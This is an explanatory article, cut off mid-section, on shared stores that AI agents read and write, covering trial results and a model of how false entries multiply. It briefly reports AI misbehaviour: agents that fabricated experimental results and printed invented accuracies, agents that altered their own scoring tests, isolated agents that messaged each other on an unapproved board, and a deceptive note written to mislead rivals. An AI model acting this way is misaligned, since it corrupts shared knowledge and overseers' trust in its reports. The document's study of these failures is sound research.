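# Shared stores of AI-generated reasoning: how agents build on each other's conclusions and how errors spread

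## What a shared store of AI conclusions is

A shared store of AI conclusions is a lasting collection of text or files that several AI agents can read and write. One agent works on a problem and writes down its conclusion. Another agent, perhaps weeks later or built on a different company's model, reads that conclusion and reasons from it. The collection may be a wiki, a preprint server or a folder of notes, and each item in it (a claim, a note, a report, a procedure) is called an entry. Researchers and companies released several such systems in 2025 and 2026, hoping that agents would accumulate knowledge instead of repeatedly solving the same problems. However, if one agent records a mistaken conclusion, any agent that reads it can repeat the mistake or build on it.

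### Agents, context and forgetting

A language model is a program that computes which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It writes by adding one token after another. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that normally stay fixed while people use the model.

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that can act. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request to search the web, open a file or run a test. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

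A model's context is the text it can see at a given moment: its instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its tools and its own earlier output. The next session starts with a fresh context and the same weights, so nothing from the old session carries over. An agent that spent three hours tracing a fault on Monday has to start again in a new session on Tuesday. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat, wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

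Keeping everything in one endless session does not solve this, because the context has a maximum length and long contexts work less well than short ones. These models are transformers, in which every token can bear on every other, so n tokens form n² pairs. A thousand tokens form a million pairs, and a hundred thousand form ten billion. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context fills, gradually and to different degrees in different models. Software can replace a long session with a summary, but the summary may drop a detail that matters later.

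The other remedy is for the agent to write notes outside its context and load them when needed. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude played a Pokémon game over thousands of steps, kept maps and tallies in such notes, and read them after each context reset. Only one agent used those notes, but notes like these become a shared store once a second agent can open them.

### One turn of the loop

*cq*, Mozilla AI's description of a store for coding agents, gives an example. Suppose the payment company Stripe refuses requests when too many arrive too quickly, but replies with status code 200, the web's ordinary signal for success, and mentions the error only in the body of the reply. An agent that does not know this will write code that mistakes a refusal for a success. Suppose also that one agent has learned this from failing tests and has written an entry about it.

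A second agent now receives a task that involves Stripe. Its turn begins with retrieval, the step that selects which entries an agent sees before it answers. The agent queries the store about Stripe and rate limits, the store's software returns the closest entries, and their text goes into the agent's context beside the user's instructions. The second agent sees only the sentence that the first agent wrote about the failing tests, not the tests themselves. It reasons from that sentence and writes code that inspects the body of each reply. If it learns something more, such as how long to wait before retrying, it writes a new entry, and a third agent may retrieve both entries.

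*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in general terms for problems whose best solution is unknown. Let x be the task and Mₜ the content of the store at step t. The agent builds a working context from Mₜ and proposes a candidate solution y. An evaluator, which is a program separate from the agent, returns E(x, y) = (s, f), where s is a score and f is feedback. The agent then adds what it has learned to the store, producing Mₜ₊₁. The paper calls these four stages retrieve, propose, evaluate and update.

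Of these stages, evaluation is the easiest for a store to leave out. In the Stripe example, it would mean sending a test request and looking at the reply. Without such a test, a conclusion passes from one agent's context into the store and then into another agent's context, and no agent checks it against a measurement.

Agents with free access to a store may also forget to consult it or add to it, so Qu and colleagues built periodic reminders into their system. One reminds an agent to write notes as it works. Another comes after a fixed number of attempts and reminds the agent to tidy the notes and turn what worked into reusable procedures. A third prompts an agent that has stopped improving to reconsider its direction.

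### Blackboard systems

Programs cooperated through a common store long before language models existed. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech, around a shared data area that they called a blackboard. Separate modules proposed syllables from the sound, words from the syllables, and phrases from the words. Each module used partial results from the blackboard and posted its own hypotheses there, along with a credibility rating for each and links to the hypotheses that supported it. The modules communicated only through the blackboard, and a scheduler chose which of them ran next.

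The designers of a blackboard had to choose a format for hypotheses in advance and program every module to read it. Language models read and write ordinary prose, so any agent can use almost any entry, even one written for a quite different purpose, and nobody has to assign roles. In CORAL, for example, the agents have no assigned roles and exchange their findings mainly through shared files. Stores can also outlast the task by months, whereas the hypotheses on Hearsay-II's blackboard concerned the utterance being processed. But a paragraph in a folder of notes has no rating or supporting links unless someone requires them, while Hearsay-II's format had places for both.

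### The main kinds of store

The store closest to human scientific practice is a preprint server, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes one built for groups of agents that carry out research and write it up. It is a research prototype that runs as a local web application. When an agent uploads a paper, the software extracts the text, and other groups can find the paper immediately. They search by meaning. A separate model converts each paper and query into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software calculates the cosine of the angle between the query's embedding a and each paper's embedding b, which is a·b / (|a||b|), and returns the papers with the highest values. In the first experiment, an agent group reviewed five papers from this server and five from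 arXiv, the preprint server used by human researchers. The ranking doesn't account for whether a paper is correct, so a false paper can rank as high as a true one on the same topic.

CORAL, a research framework from 2026, gives agents a shared directory with three parts: past attempts and their scores, notes and reflections, and skills, which are written procedures together with the scripts that carry them out. Each agent works in its own space, with shortcuts to the shared directory. Agents browse the directory, open what looks useful, and may sort its contents into sub-folders. Commercial products also use file-based stores. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents can share, with different access rights.

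In a wiki, agents go further and rework what they have read into linked pages. Andrej Karpathy described his own use of this pattern in *LLM Wiki*, published in April 2026. He contrasts it with the usual method, in which a model searches the raw files again for every question and nothing builds up. His agent reads each new source once and revises the wiki, which may involve changing 10 to 15 pages. Useful answers also become new pages. To find something, the agent first reads an index with one line per page, which he says works well up to about a hundred sources and hundreds of pages. The wiki is personal, and its readers are mostly successive sessions of one person's agent, though he suggests a version for teams.

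Karpathy names the Memex, the private, cross-linked library that Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945, as a forerunner, and remarks that Bush could not say who would maintain it. The journalist Casey Newton reports in *An LLM wiki changed how I work* that he keeps such a wiki for his beat. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built on the same idea at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. The system's agent searches, reads a page, follows its links and decides when it has enough information, within a limit of 15 tool calls.

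A commons of known faults and fixes holds much smaller entries, about the size of the Stripe example. Mozilla AI began building one, called cq, in March 2026, and anyone can install the working proof of concept. An agent queries the commons before unfamiliar work and proposes an entry when it learns something new. Other agents confirm entries or flag them as out of date. When Mozilla AI published its description of cq, it was still working out how to use the system in its own projects, so cq counts as a trial.

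Company team memory is the most commercial kind of shared store. Tencent open-sourced its agent memory software in May 2026 and added Team Memory in August. Team Memory keeps records of past conversations, procedures taken from finished work, a wiki made from documents and a map of the team's code. Each agent receives material suited to its job. Tencent Cloud's press release *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) gives the example of a bug-fixing agent that draws first on the code map and earlier troubleshooting, while an agent that analyses requirements gets the wiki and previous discussions.

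Kerner (2026) reports in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that new material in Team Memory is private until someone shares it. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for workplace channels, is in public beta and works differently. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that memory from public channels is shared across the whole workspace. Sources differ on how finished Tencent's product is. Open Source For You's *Tencent Cloud Open Sources TencentDB Agent Memory v2.0* dates a stable release to 3 August 2026, but Kerner, writing four days later, calls Team Memory a beta. The 20,000 stars are bookmarks on a code-hosting site, so they measure interest in the product, not how many teams use it.

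A store can also form without anyone planning it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved.

### Editing, checking and training

In an append-only store, agents can add entries but nobody removes or overwrites them. Schmidgall and Moor describe ways to upload, search and view papers on their server but no way to revise them, so in practice it works like an append-only store. An editable store lets agents change existing entries. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions.

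In an append-only store, a false entry remains even after a correction is added, and a later agent may retrieve it without the correction. In an editable store, the false entry can be removed, but this can also erase the evidence of what earlier agents read before they drew conclusions from it. A reader called lidorshimoni warned in a comment under Karpathy's post that repeated rewriting may also remove nuance and lead to an invented claim being accepted as fact.

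Karpathy's design combines the two. The agent never alters the original sources, rewrites the wiki pages freely and keeps an append-only log of what it did. The pages are stored in Git, a system programmers use to keep every saved version of a file, so old wording can be recovered, though agents ordinarily see only the new version.

Entries also differ in whether a machine can check them. One CORAL task is to make a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible, from a starting point of 147,734. If an entry lists a version as needing 1,103 cycles, anyone can run that version and count. No single run can settle a note that rearranging the memory reads will bring no further gain. A test can check the Stripe entry only for the day it is run, since the company may change its server.

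An entry is grounded if someone has checked its content against something outside the store, such as a measurement, a test run or an original document. An entry that could be checked but hasn't been is not grounded. Many systems ask a second language model to do the check, but its verdict should be treated with care because it is also an AI conclusion. Ming and colleagues therefore use fixed rules to find broken links, and a model to compare the statements on a page with the source the page cites. Unlike the rules, the model can be wrong, but it does check the statements against the original document.

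Reading a store also differs from being trained on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, and what the model learns affects its later answers without a label showing its source. A stored entry affects only the sessions in which it is retrieved. It can include an author and a date, the agent can cite it, and later sessions no longer receive it once somebody withdraws it. New entries are available within moments, without retraining. Agents built on different models can use the same entry, and Tencent Cloud advertises that a team's memory survives a change of model. However, an entry takes up space in the agent's context each time the agent reads it.

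Mozilla AI's case for cq rests on this difference. Language models learned a lot about programming from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, but that knowledge goes out of date, and agents then separately run into the same faults again and again. The site also gets far fewer questions now. By Mozilla AI's figures, it received over 200,000 a month at its peak in 2014 and 3,862 in December 2025. A public store would let agents read findings more recent than their training. But Stack Overflow's answers were written for people and ended up in the weights of language models, and the same could happen to a public store's entries. Withdrawing an entry would then no longer remove its influence.

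## Deciding whether agents should share: what they gain

An agent can use a store to reread its own earlier conclusions or to read those of other agents. Published trials often report these two benefits together, although an agent can reread its own notes without a shared store. Each shared entry also takes up context, and each additional agent adds to the running cost. The useful comparison is therefore between agents that share and the same number of agents working alone on the same budget, but few trials so far have made it.

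### One laboratory reading its own papers

Schmidgall and Moor published their trial of AgentRxiv in March 2025. They set up an automated laboratory, a group of agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini, and gave it one lasting goal: to find prompting methods (ways of putting questions to a model) that raise accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The smaller GPT-4o mini answered the problems, and it solved 70.2% of them with no special method. The laboratory planned an experiment, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a paper, repeating this cycle for a total of 40 papers. For each new paper, it had to review five earlier papers from the server.

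An early method reached 71.4% accuracy, later ones reached 72.8% and 74.6%, and the best, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, reached 78.2%. It has the model answer each problem twice, once with low randomness and once with high. A program turns both answers into embeddings and computes their cosine similarity. If they are similar enough, the program keeps the answer with the higher confidence score. If not, a further prompt has the model reconcile them. Schmidgall and Moor inspected the better methods by hand and judged most of them to be variations on known techniques. Some also built directly on the laboratory's own papers, as Meta-Mirror Prompting 2 did on Meta-Mirror Prompting.

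To test whether reading its own earlier papers helped the laboratory, Schmidgall and Moor repeated the procedure without giving it access to them, though it could still search arXiv. Its best accuracy levelled off at 73.4% to 73.8% after about ten papers. The laboratory that read its own papers finished more than four percentage points higher.

Some of that lead could be luck, because 78.2% is the best of 40 tries and the laboratory developed its methods on the same 500 problems used to score them. A method with a true accuracy of 74% has a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 500), or about 2 points. The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.2 standard errors above the mean, so 40 equally good methods could produce a winner near 78% by chance. This calculation overstates the problem, since all the methods faced the same questions and their errors were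 not independent. The laboratory that read nothing also had repeated chances to get lucky, but it never scored above 73.8%. Three more solo runs averaged 77.4%, so the first result was not a fluke. Schmidgall and Moor report no similar repeats for the control, which makes it the weaker side of the comparison.

The method also worked outside MATH-500, though unevenly. With GPT-4o mini, it raised accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, from 74.9% to 81.6%, and on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, from 36.4% to 38.9%. Across five models and four benchmarks, the average relative gain was 3.3%, but on GPQA the five models taken together did slightly worse with the method than without it.

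### Three laboratories on one server

Schmidgall and Moor then ran three identical laboratories at once. Each wrote 40 papers and could read the others' papers as soon as they appeared. The best method reached 79.8%, and the average across the three laboratories was 78.7%. The group reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the solo laboratory needed 23. The scale of the plot suggests that the seven are papers per laboratory. If so, the group had written about 21 papers by then, almost as many as the solo laboratory, so sharing saved time but hardly any work.

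The three laboratories wrote 120 papers for $279.60, while the solo laboratory wrote 40 for $92. The group spent about three times as much to finish 1.6 points higher. Some of the money went on repeated work, because a laboratory could not see what another was trying until the other had finished a paper, which took 1.36 hours on average.

The paper's two headline gains, 11.4% and 13.7%, follow from its accuracies (78.2/70.2 and 79.8/70.2), but some of its other percentages do not. Schmidgall and Moor put the advantage of the sharing laboratories over the three further solo runs at 3.4%. Dividing the averages (78.7/77.4) gives 1.7%, and even dividing the best sharing result by the solo average gives only 3.1%. In their list of contributions, they give the three laboratories' gain as 6.0%, but elsewhere in the paper that is the solo laboratory's gain from reading its own work (78.2/73.8). They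 also give the average cost of a paper as $3.11, while the totals work out at $2.33 for the group and $2.30 for the solo laboratory.

More seriously, some of the papers contained invented results. When code failed, a repair step sometimes removed the error by replacing the core of the method with a placeholder. Some programs ran no experiment and printed realistic accuracies generated from random values. In other cases the code was intact, but the numbers in the paper did not match the code's output. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that their scoring method encouraged this, because the language model that rated the drafts probably preferred those that claimed higher accuracy. A large share of the experiments also failed outright, with accuracy near zero.

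People checked the code and output by hand before Schmidgall and Moor reported an accuracy, so the accuracies above do not depend on the agents' own claims. Schmidgall and Moor do not say whether they also removed false papers from the server, and they describe no admission check, a test that a paper must pass before other agents can read it. Later laboratories may well have read invented results and built on them. Accuracy still rose, perhaps because each laboratory ran new experiments, in which a method that had never worked would usually fail again.

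### CORAL with and without its notes

The agents in Qu and colleagues' CORAL (April 2026) shared notes that were much shorter than papers and more specific to the task. In one note, from the task of speeding up a small program, an agent recorded that changing one operation cut the count from 1,187 to 1,181 cycles. The agent explained why the change worked, reported that the same change one level deeper made things worse, and listed what to try next. On a second task, packing irregular shapes into a grid, the agents kept a folder of approaches that had never worked.

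CORAL prompts agents to tidy the notes after every ten evaluations across the group. When three or more notes cover one topic, an agent has to write a summary that opens with the conclusion, cites the attempts behind it and gives a confidence level. The agent also updates a list of open questions and contradictions.

Qu and colleagues ran a single agent, Claude Opus 4.6, with and without the ability to write notes and skills. It did worse on all three tasks without them. On the speed task it reached 1,601 cycles, compared with 1,350 when it had them. Its packing score fell from 80.2 to 77.3, and its score for scheduling database transactions fell from 4,566 to 4,444. Because the agent was working alone and rereading its own notes, these results measure the value of memory, not of sharing.

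Four agents with a common store did better still, reaching 1,103 cycles on the speed task and 84.2 on the packing task. They also ran many more evaluations, 596 on the speed task against the single agent's 56. Qu and colleagues therefore compared the four sharing agents with the best of four independent runs. The sharing agents won on all three tasks, and the researchers conclude that extra computing alone does not explain the gain. This is good evidence for sharing, but the amount of computing was only roughly matched. If each independent run used about 56 evaluations, the four runs totalled about 224, and the sharing agents ran more than twice as many.

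In the speed task, sharing seems to have helped by letting agents build on each other's programs. Agents started from another agent's program in 36% of attempts. Those attempts set a new best score 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and produced two-thirds of all new best scores. Agents presumably chose the most promising programs to build on, so the higher success rate can't be attributed to borrowing alone.

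### Newer trials with a control

Later trials show more clearly the waste that sharing can prevent. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that improve the training of a small language model. In one test, six agents worked without any contact with each other or access to the shared list of dead ends. Within their first two experiments, five of them found the same first improvement, which was to halve the amount of text processed in each training step. Such duplicates used about a third of the budget. The agents that got further then went in different directions and ended with programs that could not be combined.

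*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compares two workers that share results, summaries and records of failure with two that cannot see each other's conclusions. Over three runs of each arrangement, the sharing workers progressed faster and reached a higher average score, and their final scores were closer together. The independent workers could also find strong programs, but took longer. Some of their programs had altered the test that scored them, and the researchers excluded these after checking by hand. With only three runs of each arrangement, the difference in speed is more convincing than the difference in final quality.

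*KernelArc* (2026) comes closer to comparing agents on an equal budget. The task was again to speed up a program, this time one that runs on graphics processors, and each run could test about 100 candidates. A single agent with private memory had all 100, while two agents with shared memory had 50 each. Over five runs of each arrangement, the pairs tended to find faster programs. Using four agents on the same budget brought no consistent further gain. The researchers warn that the arrangements differed in several ways, including the pairs' access to a leaderboard, so the result does not show how much the shared memory itself contributed.

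Sharing does not always help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), four agents worked on similar programs independently, with shared experience, or with shared experience and specialised roles. Sharing alone gave mixed results. On one task, the best program took 0.523 milliseconds when agents worked independently, about 0.593 when they shared (calculated from the reported percentages), and 0.392 when they also had roles. Sharing with roles produced the fastest program in all seven comparable cases, improving on independent work by 1.9% to 27.5%, but the researchers did not compare efficiency using equal amounts of computation.

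One reason for such failures, according to *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), is that an agent's proposals become more cautious as its history grows, and progress stalls. On a fixed budget, running more agents in parallel did not prevent a plateau. A team of four agents that also discarded part of what they had learned did best on every task, beating the strongest alternative by 1.9% to 15%. A shared history can also make agents more alike, which a later section discusses.

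The largest run to date comes from the chip company NVIDIA and had no control. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 13 agents spend nearly 12 days looking for good starting weights for a new language model, using 141 existing models but no training. The agents published 1,703 contributions to a common store and lowered the model's error from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The winning solution descended from 145 contributions by 15 accounts. This shows that agents can build long chains of work on one another's entries. As Zhang and colleagues point out, only a matched comparison could show whether sharing helped the agents discover more with the same amount of computing.

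### Stores that nobody reads

In all the successful trials the agents read the store, but agents don't always do this. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the AI Village, a public project in which 27 agents built on different companies' models work eight hours a day on shared goals such as raising money for charity. The agents write handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, but they don't point newcomers to the guides, and they later rediscover the lessons. They can now search the Village's history, but Kozobarich reports that the searchable record still has not become part of their practical memory. Her account is based on field observation and includes no count of how often agents reopened a file, but it does show that a good search tool is not enough to make agents use what they have stored.

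Kozobarich cites a simulation to support the more general claim that artifacts matter only when agents reuse them. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world in which language-model agents look for food, reproduce, die after at most 100 time steps and leave written notes behind. Agents can read and revise the notes in the main version, but in a version called Inert they can write notes and cannot see any afterwards. Agents in the Inert version wrote fewer notes (3.29 each, against 5.31 in the main version), wrote simpler ones and divided labour less. Chains of notes that built on one another reached an average maximum depth of 175 in the main version but stayed shallow in the Inert version.

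Part of this result was inevitable, since an agent can't extend a note it can't see. The result also relied on a language model to judge which notes descended from which. Measuring survival required no such judgement, and populations survived longer without readable notes. They lasted 2,251 time steps on average, compared with 1,671 when agents could read notes. The researchers suggest that agents with less to take in had an easier task. *TerraLingua* therefore supports the claim that unread notes do not accumulate, but it gives no reason to think that reading always leaves agents better off. Even when notes were readable, an average of only 41% of the agents in a community and 6% of those outside it read that community's notes.

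The systems also differ in whether agents are made to read earlier work. AgentRxiv required agents to review earlier papers. CORAL's instructions tell an agent to look at the leaderboard, notes and skills before it writes any code. In the AI Village, agents decide for themselves whether to look. This difference probably explains much of the neglect, though no trial has compared compulsory and voluntary reading on the same task.

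### When sharing is likely to pay

A team deciding whether to share should first ask whether a program can score the work. Every controlled trial that found a gain had such a score, whether it was accuracy, running time or prediction error. An agent that follows a bad note on how to make a program fast finds out when it runs the program. These trials do not cover questions without a quick test, such as a legal opinion or a market forecast, so their results should not be assumed to apply there. A bad note on such a question could go unnoticed for much longer.

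Long, difficult tasks also give agents more to share, since a task finished in a few tries leaves little for the next agent to learn. On CORAL's standard tasks, agents wrote only one note or skill for every 20 attempts, mostly progress logs. Attempts that read this material succeeded 26% of the time, against 24% for all attempts. On the speed task, agents wrote about 14 notes or skills for every 20 attempts, and attempts that read them succeeded 55% of the time, against 43% for all attempts. Agents may have consulted the store when they already had a good idea, so these gaps could overstate the benefit.

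The benefit also depends on the model. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents that kept their code, hypotheses and procedures from one research task to the next. On average, they made better use of a fixed budget, but when the researchers matched the number of candidate solutions and controlled for timing, only the agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage. It therefore makes sense for an operator to test a store with the model that will use it rather than rely on results from another model.

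Finally, the agents need a common aim. TerraLingua's agents competed for food, and one left a note warning that the south had little to eat. Its private reasoning shows it wrote the note to keep others away. Agents that work for one team have less reason to write such notes than agents from rival firms using a public store.

### A comparison at equal budget

A simple calculation shows how much reading is worthwhile for a team. Suppose the team's budget covers N experiments and agents working alone waste a fraction d of them on repeats. They complete N(1 − d) distinct experiments. If sharing removes all the repeats but reading makes each experiment use 1 + r times as much of the budget, they complete N/(1 + r). Sharing therefore yields more distinct experiments when 1/(1 + r) exceeds 1 − d. If a third of the work is repeated, as in *AutoScientists*, sharing is better as long as reading adds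 less than 50% to the budget each experiment uses. With a budget for 120 experiments and reading that adds 20%, the agents would complete 100 distinct experiments when sharing and 80 when working alone. In practice, some repeats would remain, and some are useful because they confirm a result.

AgentRxiv's three further solo runs allow a comparison with real results. Their cost in the table is an estimate that assumes each run cost as much as the first.

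| Arrangement | Papers | Cost | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory reading its own papers | 40 | $92.0 | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Three laboratories, each reading only its own papers | 120 | about $276 | 77.4% | not reported |
| Three laboratories reading one another's papers | 120 | $279.6 | 78.7% | 79.8% |

At nearly equal cost, sharing between laboratories added 1.3 points on average, or six to seven problems out of 500. A single score near 78% on this test has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The three sharing laboratories also influenced one another, so they count as one trial of sharing, not three. The true benefit could be zero or several points. Letting a laboratory read its own papers, which requires no sharing, made a larger difference of roughly four points.

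The table leaves out one arrangement with the same budget, in which a single laboratory writes all 120 papers in sequence and can read all of them. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes a test with this kind of control, where one long run receives the whole budget and four independent runs receive a quarter each. Such a test should also count the runs that produce nothing. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) points out that researchers commonly average over successful runs only, which leaves the resources spent on failed runs out of the comparison.

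## How false entries multiply in a store that agents write to

Some of the papers that Schmidgall and Moor's laboratories uploaded to AgentRxiv contained invented results. One false paper among forty does limited harm, but the harm grows if an agent accepts its conclusion and uploads a second paper repeating it, because the next agent may then find two. How readily agents repeat what they read largely determines whether false entries multiply like this or true ones come to outnumber them.

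### The copy rate

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, describe the process with one quantity, the copy rate, which they measure in each agent. Suppose a store holds n entries about a single question, and a share f of them is false. An agent reads k entries picked at random, answers the question and appends its answer. The copy rate c(j) is the probability that this answer is false when j of the k entries are false. An agent that always sided with the majority of what it read would have a copy rate of 0 when j is below k/2 and 1 when j is above k/2.

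Chance decides which entries the agent reads, but n, f and k fix the probability P(j) of each possible j. The average copy rate C weights each copy rate by that probability:

C = P(0)c(0) + P(1)c(1) + … + P(k)c(k)

C is also the probability that the next entry is false. Before the agent writes, the store contains fn false entries. Afterwards it contains n + 1 entries, of which fn + 1 are false if the new one is false, and fn if it is true. The expected new share is therefore

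C(fn + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − C)fn/(n + 1) = (fn + C)/(n + 1)

and subtracting the old share f leaves

expected change in f = (C − f)/(n + 1)

So the false share tends to rise when agents assert the falsehood more often than it occurs in the store. An agent that simply repeated one of its k entries at random would have C = f and leave the share unchanged on average. Because of the divisor n + 1, each new entry changes the share less as the store grows. For the same gap between C and f, a new entry changes the false share about 15 times as much in a store of 10 entries as in a store of 160.

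In a store that is nearly all true, an agent rarely reads more than one false entry, and it reads one with a probability of about kf. If agents never err without reading a false entry, the formula gives a C of about kf × c(1), which exceeds f only when c(1) is greater than 1/k. With k = 8, a rare falsehood spreads if agents repeat a lone false entry more than one time in eight. By the same reasoning, a store that is nearly all false gets worse if agents that read seven false entries and one true one assert the falsehood more than seven times in eight.

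### The append-only ceiling

An append-only store that starts with a true entry can never become entirely false, because that entry stays. If a store has 10 entries, 9 of them false, and agents add 150 more false ones, the false share rises to 159/160, or 99.4%, the maximum for a store of 160 entries with one true entry. Adding 15 grounded entries would lower the maximum to 159/175, or 90.9%.

An agent that reads 8 of the 160 entries at random finds the one surviving true entry only one time in 20, and it reads seven false entries alongside it. Repeated reading helps more when a smaller share of the entries is false. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and had four models answer each question eight times, using a new random selection of entries each time. A single answer was true 13% to 23% of the time, depending on the model, but at least one of the eight was true for 63%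 to 75% of the questions. A low score on single answers therefore doesn't mean that the true answer has disappeared from the store, but an agent with eight conflicting answers still needs a way to tell which is right.

### Runs that end mostly true or mostly false

Chen and colleagues tested this loop with language models, using invented companies so that no model could know the answer from training. In one example, the true entries give the quarterly revenue of Palgrove Dynamics as 28.35 million and the false ones as 28.36 million. In the main test, each run began with ten entries, nine of them false. The agent read eight random entries, answered a plain question and added its answer to the store, repeating this 150 times. The prompt did not warn about errors. They used five models with freely available weights and 8 to 27 billion parameters.

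The work is a preprint, and the researchers plan to release their code and records only after a journal or conference accepts it. They say they fixed most of their criteria before collecting the data, but nobody outside the group can yet check the dates. They also grade 87 claims of their own and list 37 as withdrawn, failed, corrected, undecidable or limited.

In the first 15 runs, eight stores ended with at most 31% false entries, seven with at least 51%, and none in between. Those runs covered only three topics, too few to rely on, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 44 new ones, for 220 runs. Of these, 39 ended in the lower group, 173 in the upper group and 8 in between, where an even spread would have put about 45. The near-even split in the first test had come from its three topics, but few runs ended in the middle in either test. The mean final share of false entries was 79%,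 which is a poor guide to individual runs because only 18 of the 220 ended within ten percentage points of it.

Two runs of the model gemma-3-27b show how the stores diverge. In both, seven of the first eight entries the agent selected were false. In one run it answered correctly, went on to give the true figure in 148 of 150 answers, and left a store in which 7% of entries were false. In the other it repeated the false figure, never gave the true one, and left a store in which 99.4% of entries were false.

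The copy rates below come from the 220 runs. The last column gives the share of each model's runs that ended with a false majority.

| Model | 1 of 8 false | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Runs ending mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 3% | 5% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
| granite-4.1-8b | 1% | 13% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
| phi-4 | 5% | 6% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 73% |
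| ministral-8b | 3% | 4% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| qwen3-8b | 0% | 31% | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The first two figures for qwen3-8b are based on only 2 and 16 readings, because most of the entries in its stores were rarely true. A few false entries had little effect on the other models, but seven false entries out of eight nearly always led them to a false conclusion.

These rates may explain why the first answers matter so much. At the start, one entry in ten is true, and a selection of eight includes it 80% of the time. For gemma-3-27b, C is then 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.94, which is barely above the false share of 0.90, so the store is nearly balanced. If the first answer is false, C rises slightly to 0.95. If it is true, the store has two true entries among eleven, selections with six false entries become common, and C drops to 0.51. For granite-4.1-8b the drop is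 smaller, from 0.89 to 0.73. Chen and colleagues observed that in 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction the false share had moved after two steps matched the final outcome. Waiting until step 30 gave no better forecast. They consider this early timing unexplained, but the calculation accounts for at least part of it.

They also replaced each model with a simple program that gave false answers at the model's measured copy rates. With the rates in the table, the program predicted every model's share of mostly false runs to within nine percentage points. Predictions from rates measured on the original three topics were much less accurate. For gemma-3-27b, they gave 9%, while the actual share was 68%. Anyone who uses a copy rate for prediction should measure it on dozens of topics.

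In 20 runs that began with only one false entry in ten, gemma-3-27b ended with a false majority in 10. Based on the table, its first answer should have been false about 2% of the time (0.8 × 0.03), so almost none of these stores should have ended with a false majority. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the copy rate also depends on the topic. The table's figures for few false entries come mostly from runs in which the true answer was already winning, perhaps because the model found the true answer more plausible. In a separate test on nine topics, all five models ended with mostly false stores on four topics and mostly true ones on the other five. Differences between topics could also explain why larger stores were barely more predictable. Chen and colleagues expected an eightfold increase in starting entries to narrow the spread of outcomes by a factor of 2.83, but it narrowed by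 a factor of only 1.07.

### Known facts, other models and several falsehoods

Invented companies are a hard case because the model has learned nothing about them that it could check the store against. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two of the five models with 36 capitals from Wikidata, an open database of facts, using another real capital as the false answer. When nine in ten entries were false at the start, about 17% of the stores ended mostly false (calculated from the reported subgroups), compared with 76% for the same two models on invented companies. When every entry in the selection was false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the capitals they had learned least well, 41% for those they had learned best, and 100% for invented companies.

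Knowledge from training therefore protects a store. But agents mostly need a store for things that training did not teach them, such as last week's fault in a payment service. Entries about these things are probably more like the invented companies than the capitals.

The Wikidata runs also tested the one-in-eight threshold. In 360 runs that started with one false entry in ten, the threshold gave the right direction of change 353 times. This is weaker support than it appears. The test used the copy rate measured in each run, so it checked the model's consistency more than its ability to forecast. Also, only about 19 of the 360 stores ended mostly false, so a forecast that every store would improve could have been right up to 341 times.

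Chen and colleagues expected stronger models to resist false entries, and predicted that fewer than half of these models' runs would end with mostly false entries. All 20 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs ended that way, as did 14 of GPT-4o's 20. Both were already older models when the preprint appeared, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it does show that greater capability alone does not necessarily help. A reader who finds seven entries that agree and one that does not, with no other evidence, has some reason to side with the seven. But it would be a mistake to count them as seven separate observations when most of them repeat earlier entries.

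Disagreement among the false entries did not protect the stores either. In 200 runs, the researchers planted three different wrong figures instead of one. When the figures were close together, 87% of the stores ended mostly false, and when they were far apart, 97% did. The wrong figure that an agent happened to repeat first soon outnumbered the others.

### When grounded entries arrive

Checking entries against outside evidence takes work, so a team can add only a limited number of these grounded entries and has to decide when to add them. Adding one to a store of n entries introduces no falsehood, so it multiplies f, the fraction of entries that are false, by n/(n + 1). The proportional reduction is largest when the store is small.

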